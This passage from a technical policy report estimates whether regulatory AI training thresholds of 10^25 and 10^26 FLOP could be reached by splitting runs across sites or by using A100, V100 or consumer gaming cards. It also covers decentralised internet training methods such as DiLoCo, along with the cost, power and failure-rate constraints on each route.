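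Both estimates depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. If it follows Zhang and colleagues' formula, utilisation starts to fall at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a broader study of power, chips, data and latency, concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Even the lowest of these estimates is a hundred times the American threshold and ten times 10^27. At the levels lawmakers use, the limits affect how quickly a developer can finish but don't prevent a 90-day run.

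### Training across several sites

Developers have already split a single training run above the European threshold across data centres. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes using TPUs in several data centres to train Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The frequent communication stayed within groups of 4,096 chips, and data parallelism connected the groups.

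Google used the same approach for its next generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 chips, again in multiple data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. The distances between sites are mostly unknown. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published exact figures for Gemini 1.5 or GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as near one another. These runs are good evidence that a training run can span several buildings, but weak evidence that it can span long distances.

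The clearest long-distance case is a test in which Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The single-site comparison run used 3,072 chips, about a tenth of the H100 reference case for 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network to connect its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. In the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes "a network of sites" supporting a single training job, but the company names no model trained that way.

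Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of about 3.7 million Blackwell chips, spread over 23 sites near American gas power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites. At 30% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

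The sites use data parallelism, so they have to exchange gradients once per update. For this much text, the study estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million updates of just under five seconds each. The sites can spend up to a quarter of a second on each exchange without lengthening the run by more than about 5%. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, which leaves most of that time for sending gradients for the model's 72 trillion parameters. This requires links of 6,000 trillion bits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The study estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

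In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected utilisation to fall at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and this run is larger. The new study assumes that the batch is much larger and that engineers have solved the communication problems within each site. It therefore shows that distance between sites adds little to those problems, but not that a run of this size would work.

The same method gives the bandwidth needed to split a run of 10^26 FLOP between sites. The 650-billion-parameter model has 10.4 trillion bits of gradients in BF16, and each update takes 11 seconds. Sending the gradients in 5% of that time requires about 20 trillion bits per second. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibres carries 51 trillion bits per second, so a single pair would be enough between neighbouring sites. A business internet connection of 10 billion bits per second would need 17 minutes for each exchange.

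Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split between clusters with data parallelism, because the volume of gradients grows with the total number of parameters. The clusters can instead divide the model's layers between them and send intermediate results, whose volume doesn't grow with the number of experts. In Meta's tests on 128 H100s, with the links between clusters at a sixteenth of full bandwidth, a model with 128 experts trained 49% faster this way than with data parallelism. For a 17-billion-parameter dense model on 64 H100s at the same ratio, data parallelism was 28% faster. The better method therefore depends on the model, but these tests were small, and Meta also measured packet loss between regions at more than 20 times the rate within a building.

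Sites can use slower links if they exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates before it shares the changes. These updates differ from those a single cluster would calculate, so tests have to show that the model is just as good. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites don't wait for one another, and a central program combines the changes from whichever sites have sent them. In simulations of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The models matched ordinary training in Google's tests, but the experiments used only thousands of real chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one such run, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained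 across four American regions over links of 2–5 billion bits per second.

### Does a cluster have to be in one place?

Companies still prefer a single large campus if they can get the power. Epoch AI points out that long links can fail, that each site needs its own permits, and that a future training method might need more communication than the links allow. It expects companies to split their clusters mainly when one location can't supply enough electricity. For example, American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 MW. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 28 to 49 MW, so power supply gives a company little reason to split it.

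A developer trying to stay below a limit on chips per site would have a reason to split a cluster of any size across several sites. Ten sites with 3,250 H100s each would need about 5 MW per site for computing equipment. Each site could reach only 10^25 FLOP in 90 days alone, but together they could reach 10^26 with one pair of fibres between neighbouring sites. Even a site with 325 H100s would have enough memory for a full copy of the 650-billion-parameter model.

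Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because the chips that generate rollouts have to receive updated parameters and send back text but don't have to exchange gradients. For Beam, these chips made up about four-fifths of those used in reinforcement learning, so a developer could place them elsewhere and keep just the remaining fifth together on one site.

A definition based on the building would therefore miss some clusters that can cross the threshold. Sastry and colleagues' definition would include them because it covers any computing power that can work as a single system, but applying it requires knowing which sites share an operator and a fast private connection. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. This is reasonable for estimating power use, but it could count two unconnected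 clusters as one and the ten connected sites as ten.

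## Could 10^26 FLOP be reached on A100 or V100 chips?

A manufacturer can build controls into new AI chips, but it can't easily add them to chips it has already sold. A scheme that covered only new chips would therefore leave out every older chip that still works. The V100 (2017) and its successor, the A100 (2020), are among the oldest still in use.

### The A100 at 10^26 FLOP

In the reference case, 10^26 FLOP takes about 103,000 A100s. The largest known A100 cluster had 25,000, about a quarter as many, if the leak about OpenAI's training of GPT-4 is right. Meta's largest had 16,000, which Meta said was the most its network design allowed, according to HPCwire's *Facebook Parent Meta’s New AI Supercomputer Will Be ‘World’s Fastest’* (2022). At 40% MFU, 25,000 A100s would need just over a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 16,000 would need 19 months.

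Meta has already used A100s on nearly this scale, though not for one model. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. In 11 months, the clusters ran 4 million jobs and used more than 150 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of the 223 million that 10^26 FLOP takes on A100s.

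Nvidia sold far more than 103,000 A100s. Epoch AI estimates sales of about 896,000 from early 2022 to the end of 2023, plus 121,000 A800s, a version for China with the same peak rate. These figures come from dividing Nvidia's revenue by an assumed price of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, so their accuracy depends on that assumption. In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, grew by the equivalent of 2.1 million A100s over roughly the same period. That is about twice the newer estimate, perhaps partly because Ampere includes cheaper chips such as the A40.

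It is much less clear how many A100s still run. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If A100s last three years, almost all will be gone by the end of 2026, but if they last six, almost all will still be working. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), with data up to October 2026, describes the A100 as a legacy chip that nobody builds new clusters from, and notes that several operators are retiring theirs. It counts 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, against 460,904 chips of the H100's generation. Even if one owner had all the tracked A100s, it would have only 40% of the chips in the reference case, though the true number of A100s is probably much higher because the index relies on public disclosures.

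The A100 is well suited to large training runs. The 650-billion-parameter model from the earlier memory example would fill 130 A100s with 80 GB each, the same number as H100s, or 260 of the 40 GB version. The links between A100s in a server carry 600 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100. But an A100 does less than a third as much arithmetic, so it has about twice as much link capacity per operation. This makes it easier to keep the chip computing instead of waiting for data, and ByteDance reached an MFU of 55% on 12,288 chips of this generation.

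That level may not hold for 100,000 chips working on one model. The critical batch size for the example model is about 36 million tokens, or 4,500 texts of 8,000 tokens. With eight chips per server, the H100 reference cluster has about one server for each text, while the A100 cluster has almost three. The A100 servers would therefore have to split each text and exchange results over slower links. A developer could avoid this by using half as many chips for 180 days.

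The A100 also lacks FP8, so the A100 cluster is about five times, rather than three times, as large as an H100 cluster training in FP8, which would need an estimated 21,100 H100s. The A100s alone would draw 41 megawatts (MW). If other equipment adds the same proportion of power as it does for H100s, the cluster would need 88 MW, three times as much as the Blackwell cluster for the same training compute.

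### The V100 at 10^26 FLOP

The V100 has a peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s and comes with 16 or 32 GB of memory. It doesn't support BF16, so developers train on it in FP16, an older 16-bit format. If utilisation is 30%, each chip does 37.5 trillion useful FLOP/s, and reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 343,000 V100s.

Training is more delicate in FP16 than in BF16 because FP16 has 5 exponent bits instead of 8, so it covers a much narrower range of sizes. The smallest positive number it can store is about 6 × 10^-8, and many of the gradients calculated in the backward pass are smaller than that. A gradient of 2 × 10^-8 would be rounded to zero, and the model would learn nothing from it. Developers therefore use loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a number such as 1,024 before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times as large, and the gradients are divided by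 1,024 in 32-bit arithmetic before the parameters are updated. If the multiplier is too high, some gradients exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504, and the software skips that update and tries a smaller multiplier. Loss scaling takes little time, but it adds another possible source of failure in a long run.

Software support for the V100 is ending gradually. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that version 13 of CUDA, the company's programming tools, can't build programs for the chip. Developers can stay on version 12.9, and Nvidia will support the last compatible driver until mid-2028. PyTorch, which many developers use for training, dropped the V100 from its main builds in version 2.11. According to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, keeping it would have prevented updates to an Nvidia library that no longer supports the chip. PyTorch's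 *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* confirms that the next version still has a legacy build that works on V100s. A V100 owner can still train models, but has to do without newer software or adapt it.

The chip's small memory is a bigger problem. The 650-billion-parameter model would fill 325 V100s with 32 GB or 650 with 16 GB, before storing any intermediate results. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s with 16 GB each and used it to run language models. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters multiplies the arithmetic per token by about nine. The number of tokens each chip processed per second fell 12-fold on H100s but 148-fold on the V100 cluster, even with custom software that could divide the model into as many as 80 stages. Training processes more text at once than running a model does, so the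 loss in training could be smaller. But the result makes 30% look optimistic for the 650-billion-parameter model, which is nine times as large as the 70-billion-parameter one.

The shortage of text in each batch would also be worse than with A100s, because the cluster would have 42,900 servers, nearly ten for each text. In Cao and colleagues' cluster, two V100s share a network connection of 100 gigabits per second, so each has about a quarter of the network bandwidth of an A100 in Meta's 16,000-chip cluster. A developer would probably have to use fewer chips and accept a run of a year or more.

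At 300 watts each, the chips would draw 103 MW. The same allowance for other equipment as before brings the total to about 220 MW. Getting a US grid connection of that size takes more than 55 months, and Nvidia will have stopped supporting the chip by then.

Supply is also tight. Epoch AI estimates that V100-generation chips provided 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equal to about 650,000 V100s, and one developer would need more than half of them.

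No known training run on V100s comes close to 10^26 FLOP. The best-known model trained on them is OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/320 of the American threshold. Meta had 22,000 V100s in a single cluster, but used them for 35,000 jobs a day (Meta, 2022). Training a model with tens of billions of parameters took nine weeks on that cluster, compared with three weeks on Meta's first 6,080 A100s. If all 22,000 V100s had trained one model at 30% utilisation, they would have needed almost four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

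### The same chips at 10^25 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more practical to reach on A100s. In the reference case, it takes about 10,300 of them, fewer than the 16,000 Meta had in one cluster. That cluster would reach the threshold in 58 days, and OpenAI probably passed it on A100s with GPT-4.

The difficulties with large clusters also mostly disappear at 10^25 FLOP. At 40 tokens per parameter, that much compute trains a model with about 204 billion parameters, which fills the memory of 41 A100s with 80 GB each. The critical batch size falls to about 21 million tokens, but that is still two texts per server. The cluster would need about 9 MW.

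With V100s, 10^25 FLOP takes 34,300 chips and about 22 MW. That is about 1.5 times as many chips as Meta's V100 cluster had, and that cluster would have needed about 140 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The model would fill the memory of 102 V100s with 32 GB each, and there would be more servers than texts in each batch, so the run would be awkward but probably feasible. It would use about 30 times as much compute as GPT-3's training run.

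### Do old chips fail more often?

The available studies counted different things, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable. The table converts them to chip-hours and includes Meta's Llama 3.1 run on H100s.

| Chips | What counts as a failure | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 16,000 A100s | Server or hardware fault that stopped a job | 29,500 |
| Meta's 8,000 A100s | Server or hardware fault that stopped a job | 82,000 |
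| 16,384 H100s, Llama 3.1 | Any unexpected interruption | 50,000 |
| 128 second-hand V100s | Any incident, including resets | 19,300 |
| 128 second-hand V100s | Fault that required a replacement part | 140,000 |

Cao and colleagues ran a cluster of 128 V100s continuously for a year and had to replace only one of the chips. They recorded 58 incidents, and restarting the software or the server fixed 50 of them. They also had to replace five CPUs and two network cards. But they had stress-tested the V100s and discarded weak ones before building the cluster, and one cluster of this size is a small sample.

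Kokolis and colleagues found that the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster varied by a factor of seven over the year. A faulty driver caused one peak, and bad network links on a few servers caused another. Age was evidently not the main influence, at least while the chips were fairly new. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed A100s and A40s on an American university's supercomputer for two and a half years. The average server was available 99.5% of the time, and they estimated that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more chips to cover failures. For the A100 reference case, that is 5,000 to 21,000 spares.

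The longest record, from the Titan supercomputer, is less encouraging. Titan ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 GPUs, and its operators replaced so many that *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 30,000. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the Titan data and reports that the GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average, though those installed in 2017 were considerably more reliable. *GATE* uses a failure rate of 0.3 per year, at which a cluster would lose about 7% of its chips during a 90-day run. Titan's original chips date from 2012, so they are weak evidence about the A100. None of these studies follows A100s into their fifth or sixth year, which many have now reached.

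Even at the failure rates already measured, the number of chips needed would make 10^26 FLOP difficult to reach. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, 103,000 A100s would have a failure every 17 minutes. If each restart took about ten minutes, as in Beam's pretraining, the cluster would lose more than a third of its time. A cluster of 10,300 would have a failure every three hours and lose about 5%. At the rate of all incidents in Cao and colleagues' cluster, 343,000 V100s would have an incident every three and a half minutes, and 34,300 would have one every 34 minutes. A developer would need a system that keeps training while servers drop out and come back.

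### What would it cost?

Cao and colleagues collected prices in March 2026. The price of a 16 GB V100 had fallen from $10,000 at launch to $60 in bulk, and that of a 40 GB A100 from $12,000 to $1,900. The table multiplies the chip counts above by these prices. The B200 price is for a new chip and includes its share of the server cost, while the others are for second-hand chips alone.

| Chip | Price | Price per trillion FLOP/s of peak | Cost for 10^25 | Cost for 10^26 |
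|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $60 | $0.48 | $2 million | $21 million |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | $6 | $20 million | $196 million |
| A100, 80 GB | $5,800 | $19 | $60 million | $597 million |
| H100 | $18,500 | $19 | $60 million | $601 million |
| B200 | $75,000 | $33 | $107 million | $1.07 billion |

Old chips are cheap for the arithmetic they can do. The V100 cluster cost about $172 per chip at 2026 prices, including second-hand servers and network equipment. At that rate, 343,000 chips would cost $59 million. Electricity for 90 days would add about $38 million, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the hardware prices reflect low demand, and a buyer who wanted half the world's V100s would drive them up. The total also leaves out the building and the much more complex network that such a cluster would need.

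Most developers would compare this with renting newer chips. In the reference case, an A100 does 32% as much useful work per hour as an H100, so it is worth renting only at less than a third of the H100's price, or about a fifth if the H100 trains in FP8. A V100 would have to cost less than a tenth as much as an H100. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 is equivalent to about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million and 10^26 FLOP $140 million. Buying 40 GB A100s for a single run costs more than renting H100s, even without servers, though the developer could use the A100s again for later runs.

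For 10^25 FLOP, buying V100s and powering them for 90 days would cost about $10 million on paper, $4 million less than renting H100s. A developer who can rent H100s has little reason to take on tens of thousands of ageing chips for that saving. Someone who can't rent them, because of export controls or because a monitoring scheme would detect it, might still choose V100s. A company that already owns a large A100 cluster might also use its older chips, since the electricity for 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $1.5 million.

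| Chips and threshold | Physically possible? | Affordable? | Sensible for someone with alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 10^26 | Yes, but no known cluster could finish within a year | For a large company or a government | No |
| A100, 10^25 | Yes, and OpenAI has probably done it | For a medium-sized company | Yes, for an owner of an existing cluster |
| V100, 10^26 | Doubtful within 90 days | On paper, if prices held | No |
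| V100, 10^25 | Probably, but untested | For a medium-sized company | No |

### What would a control on new chips miss?

A scheme to enforce the 10^26 FLOP threshold could leave out V100s with little risk. A100s matter at that threshold only if a government or a very large company gathers several of the biggest clusters, or runs one for a year. Such an effort would be fairly conspicuous, because an 88 MW cluster is close to the size that Epoch AI tracks.

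A scheme that left out A100s would have a serious gap at 10^25 FLOP. The A100s and A800s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 would fill about 100 clusters of 10,300 chips, each needing only about 9 MW. A skilled developer could reach 10^25 FLOP with 8,240 chips at 50% utilisation, or with half as many over 180 days. To enforce the European threshold, a scheme would therefore have to register existing A100 clusters of a few thousand chips or more. V100s matter much less, since a cluster would need more than 30,000 of them, but a register could include the few V100 clusters that large. The gap will shrink as the chips wear out. If they last no more than six years, most A100s will be gone by the end of 2029.

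A scheme that began with chips made in 2027 would miss all the H100s and Blackwell chips already in use, a much larger gap than missing the A100s and V100s. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding sales to China, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for more than 300 clusters of either 32,500 H100s or 14,300 B200s, each of which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

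## Could 10^26 FLOP be reached on consumer graphics cards?

Gaming graphics cards also have tensor cores, so they can train language models. Each is much slower than an H100, but there are very many of them. *Agora*, by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, describes a very large pool of these cards that large-scale training doesn't use.

### The raw count

Nvidia rates its RTX 4090 at 165.2 trillion dense FLOP/s in BF16 and the newer RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion. Pluralis measured an MFU of about 20% on the parts of a model that its contributors' cards trained, and 36–39% on the parts it ran itself, so 30% is a reasonable middle value. The table gives the number of cards needed for a 90-day run.

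| Card | Memory | Power | 10^25 at 30% | 10^26 at 20% | 10^26 at 30% | 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 450 W | 25,900 | 389,000 | 259,000 | 195,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 575 W | 20,500 | 307,000 | 205,000 | 153,000 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 700 W | 4,330 | 65,000 | 43,300 | 32,500 |

About 260,000 RTX 4090s would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP. That number alone doesn't make the run impossible, since Amazon already has about 700,000 Trainium2 chips on one campus.

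The peak rate is even easier to get wrong for gaming cards than for AI chips. Nvidia's specification also lists 330.3 trillion FLOP/s for the 4090 in FP16, once with sparsity and once for a mode that adds up the products in 16 bits. Training normally needs 32-bit sums, which these cards calculate at half the speed. *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains the difference. The "AI TOPS" figure for the 5090, 3,352 trillion operations per second, is for FP4 with sparsity. It is 16 times the BF16 rate, so using it would give a falsely low count of 12,800 cards.

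Nvidia's documents also give different FP8 speeds for the RTX 4090. The original white paper lists 660.6 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit sums, and the later one lists 330.3 trillion. The lower figure is safer. With the estimated FP8 speed-up of 1.5, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 173,000 RTX 4090s.

### Cards in a data centre

A developer could put the cards in ordinary servers, eight to a server. The 650-billion-parameter model from the earlier memory example would then need 325 RTX 5090s in 41 servers, compared with 17 servers of H100s.

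The cards in a server have no fast direct links to each other, so they exchange data through the slots that connect them to the rest of the machine. Counting both directions, the 5090's slot carries about 128 GB per second and the 4090's half that, compared with 900 GB per second for the links between H100s. This slows tensor parallelism, which needs the most frequent communication. Spreading each copy of the model over more servers also puts more traffic on the network.

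A batch also has too few texts to give each server its own, as it would with A100s or V100s. The 205,000 RTX 5090s fill 25,600 servers, more than five for each of the 4,500 texts in a batch.

A cluster of either type of card would draw about 117 MW for 10^26 FLOP. If other equipment adds the same proportion as it does for H100s, the total is about 250 MW, five times the H100 reference case. Electricity for 90 days would cost about $43 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the cards failed as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 260,000 would have a failure every 12 minutes.

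Cost is another argument against consumer cards. The H100s in the reference case cost about $600 million second-hand. Consumer cards would be cheaper only if an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,900 or a 4090 less than $2,300, not counting servers and the extra electricity. Renting H100s for a single run would cost about $140 million, or $680 for each 5090 they replace, which is far below the price of a top gaming card. Building a cluster of consumer cards therefore makes little sense for anyone who can buy or rent AI chips.

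A data centre of gaming cards is more practical at 10^25 FLOP. It would need 20,500 RTX 5090s and about 25 MW of power, and would have roughly one server for each text in the batch.

### Cards in homes

Cards in homes need no new building or grid connection, but they have only ordinary internet links. At 100 Mbit/s, sending the 650-billion-parameter model's 1.3 TB of gradients once takes about 29 hours. Standard data parallelism sends them at each of the run's 720,000 updates, so communication alone would take 2,400 years.

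Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reaches a similar result for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With 32-bit gradients and a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, training would take about 5,000 years.

Home users also switch their machines off. During a run in 2026, Pluralis had about 61 contributors connected at any time and recorded 607 departures in roughly five weeks, so the average stay was a little over three days. At that rate, a network of 260,000 cards would lose about one every second. When a machine leaves, Pluralis's software sends its work to another machine that holds the same part of the model, but no run has tested this with more than about a hundred machines at once.

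### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, the Google method that lets sites share their changes less often, works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same model.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of local updates, such as 100 or 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.

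If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites end the round with 1.02 and 1.04, the average change is 0.03. In the simplest version, both sites begin the next round with 1.03. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 local updates per round with only a small loss in quality. Syncing once every 500 updates instead of after each one cuts the traffic 500-fold.

SparseLoCo, a successor, also reduces how much each site sends. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model with 72 billion parameters. SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block then takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number and 73 times fewer than in BF16. Each site saves what it didn't send and adds it to the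 next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

The table applies these methods to the 650-billion-parameter model over a 100 Mbit/s link.

| How often sites communicate | Compression | Time per exchange | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | None | 29 hours | 2,400 years |
| Every 500 updates | None | 29 hours | 4.7 years |
| Every 30 updates, as in Covenant-72B | 73-fold | 24 minutes | 13 months |
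| Every 500 updates | 73-fold | 24 minutes | 24 days |

The last row would fit into a 90-day run, but it combines the longest interval from one experiment with the strongest compression from another. It also leaves out downloads. In Lidin and colleagues' system, each site downloads every other site's compressed changes. This is manageable with 20 sites, but with more than about 73, each site would download more than one full set of uncompressed gradients.

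Other successors try to keep chips from waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies differ slightly instead of making them identical after each round. In Pluralis's version, machines average 5% of their parameters every 20 updates, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 updates.

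All of these methods change what the model learns. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can match or beat ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute, but that it reduces communication by combining the sites' changes less effectively. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. A FLOP threshold would still count all of that compute, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP across 10,000 sites might be only about as capable as one trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a data centre.

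### Splitting the model between homes

DiLoCo requires each site to hold the whole model, which would take 325 graphics cards, more than any home has. Pluralis therefore splits the model by layers and gives each machine one stage of a pipeline. The machines pass intermediate results over the internet, and a restriction built into the model makes these results about 100 times smaller.

The 650-billion-parameter model would be hard to fit into this design. If it had 120 layers, each layer would have 5.4 billion parameters and need 87 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Pluralis moves the optimiser's data to the computer's ordinary memory. If the master copy of the parameters went there too, the card would hold only the working parameters and gradients, about 22 GB per layer. That fits on an RTX 5090 but leaves almost no spare memory on a 4090.

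A more serious problem is keeping all the cards busy. In a pipeline with one card per stage, only one card works on a given text at any moment. With 4,500 texts in a batch, at most 4,500 of the 205,000 cards could work at once, so a run planned for 90 days would take about 11 years. At 10^25 FLOP, the batch holds about 2,600 texts for 20,500 cards, so the run would take nearly two years. Halving the length of the texts would halve both times.

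Data centres avoid this by dividing the work on each text among several chips with fast links. A home network would have to divide this work over the internet, train on much larger batches, or let each update use older results. Pluralis has experimented with dividing the work between machines, and its runs already tolerate some delay, but none has used anywhere near 200,000 cards.

Reinforcement learning suits home machines better, because machines that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate rollouts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. But training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trained on every rollout, home machines that did all the generating would supply only a quarter of the total compute.

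### The largest public runs

The table lists public pretraining runs over the internet. FLOP are 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured them.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | MFU | Factor below 10^25 | Factor below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s | About 22% | 21 | 210 |
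| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – | 35 | 350 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10B | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | – | 170 | 1,700 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Gaming and professional cards | 24% | 320 | 3,200 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13B | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Mixed | – | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5B | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Mixed | – | 6,100 | 61,000 |

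Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 were trained on data-centre chips, so they show what is possible over internet links but provide little evidence about gaming cards. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s. The reference case's 14,300 B200s could repeat the whole Covenant-72B run in about ten hours.

Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5% for Covenant-72B, but this is the share of time the chips spent training instead of communicating, not MFU. In each 20-minute round, a participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens, which takes 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight B200s could have done 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP in that time at their peak, so MFU was about 24%, or 22% including the 70 seconds of communication.

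The link speeds in the same paper don't quite match the exchange time it reports. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 Mbit/s, but at 14 bits per number each participant had to send about 16 billion bits. That would take 143 seconds, twice the time they report for the whole exchange. The figures fit much better if the speeds are in megabytes per second. The connections would then be eight times as fast as stated, and the run would be weaker evidence about training over home internet connections.

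The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing, although Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes its training run as a test of whether such training works at all.

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on consumer hardware. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had professional or data-centre cards such as the L40S. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own alongside about 60 contributors at a time. Its machines for the first and last stages alone supplied 30% of the network's peak rate. Half of the contributors' machines had more than 500 GB of system memory, which is more than a typical gaming computer has. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs also include cloud machines and small commercial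 operators.

The chip formula works for this mixed network. Its peak rate of 39,700 trillion FLOP/s, 24% MFU and 40 days give 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 8% above the measured total. Per unit of peak rate, Pluralis processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable H100 cluster. Pluralis-8B's training loss was slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre. Their final losses can't be compared because the reference run stopped after 27,000 updates, while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression reduced quality.

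### Will the gap close?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest data-centre runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. But Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience the year before. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same network. Training that model on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if all its parameters were active.

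Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker", although internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. Slow links matter less for pipelines as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. Epoch AI also thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit soon. It estimates that better compression could allow a run with 64 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and that overlapping communication with training could multiply this by another four. Together these would reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but well below the American one.

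The first argument for a lasting limit is that chips have to communicate often, normally exchanging updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. DiLoCo weakens this argument because sites no longer communicate at every update. The limits from model size are harder to avoid. Wider layers reduce communication relative to computation, but they need more memory, and memory on top gaming cards grew only from 24 to 32 GB in one generation.

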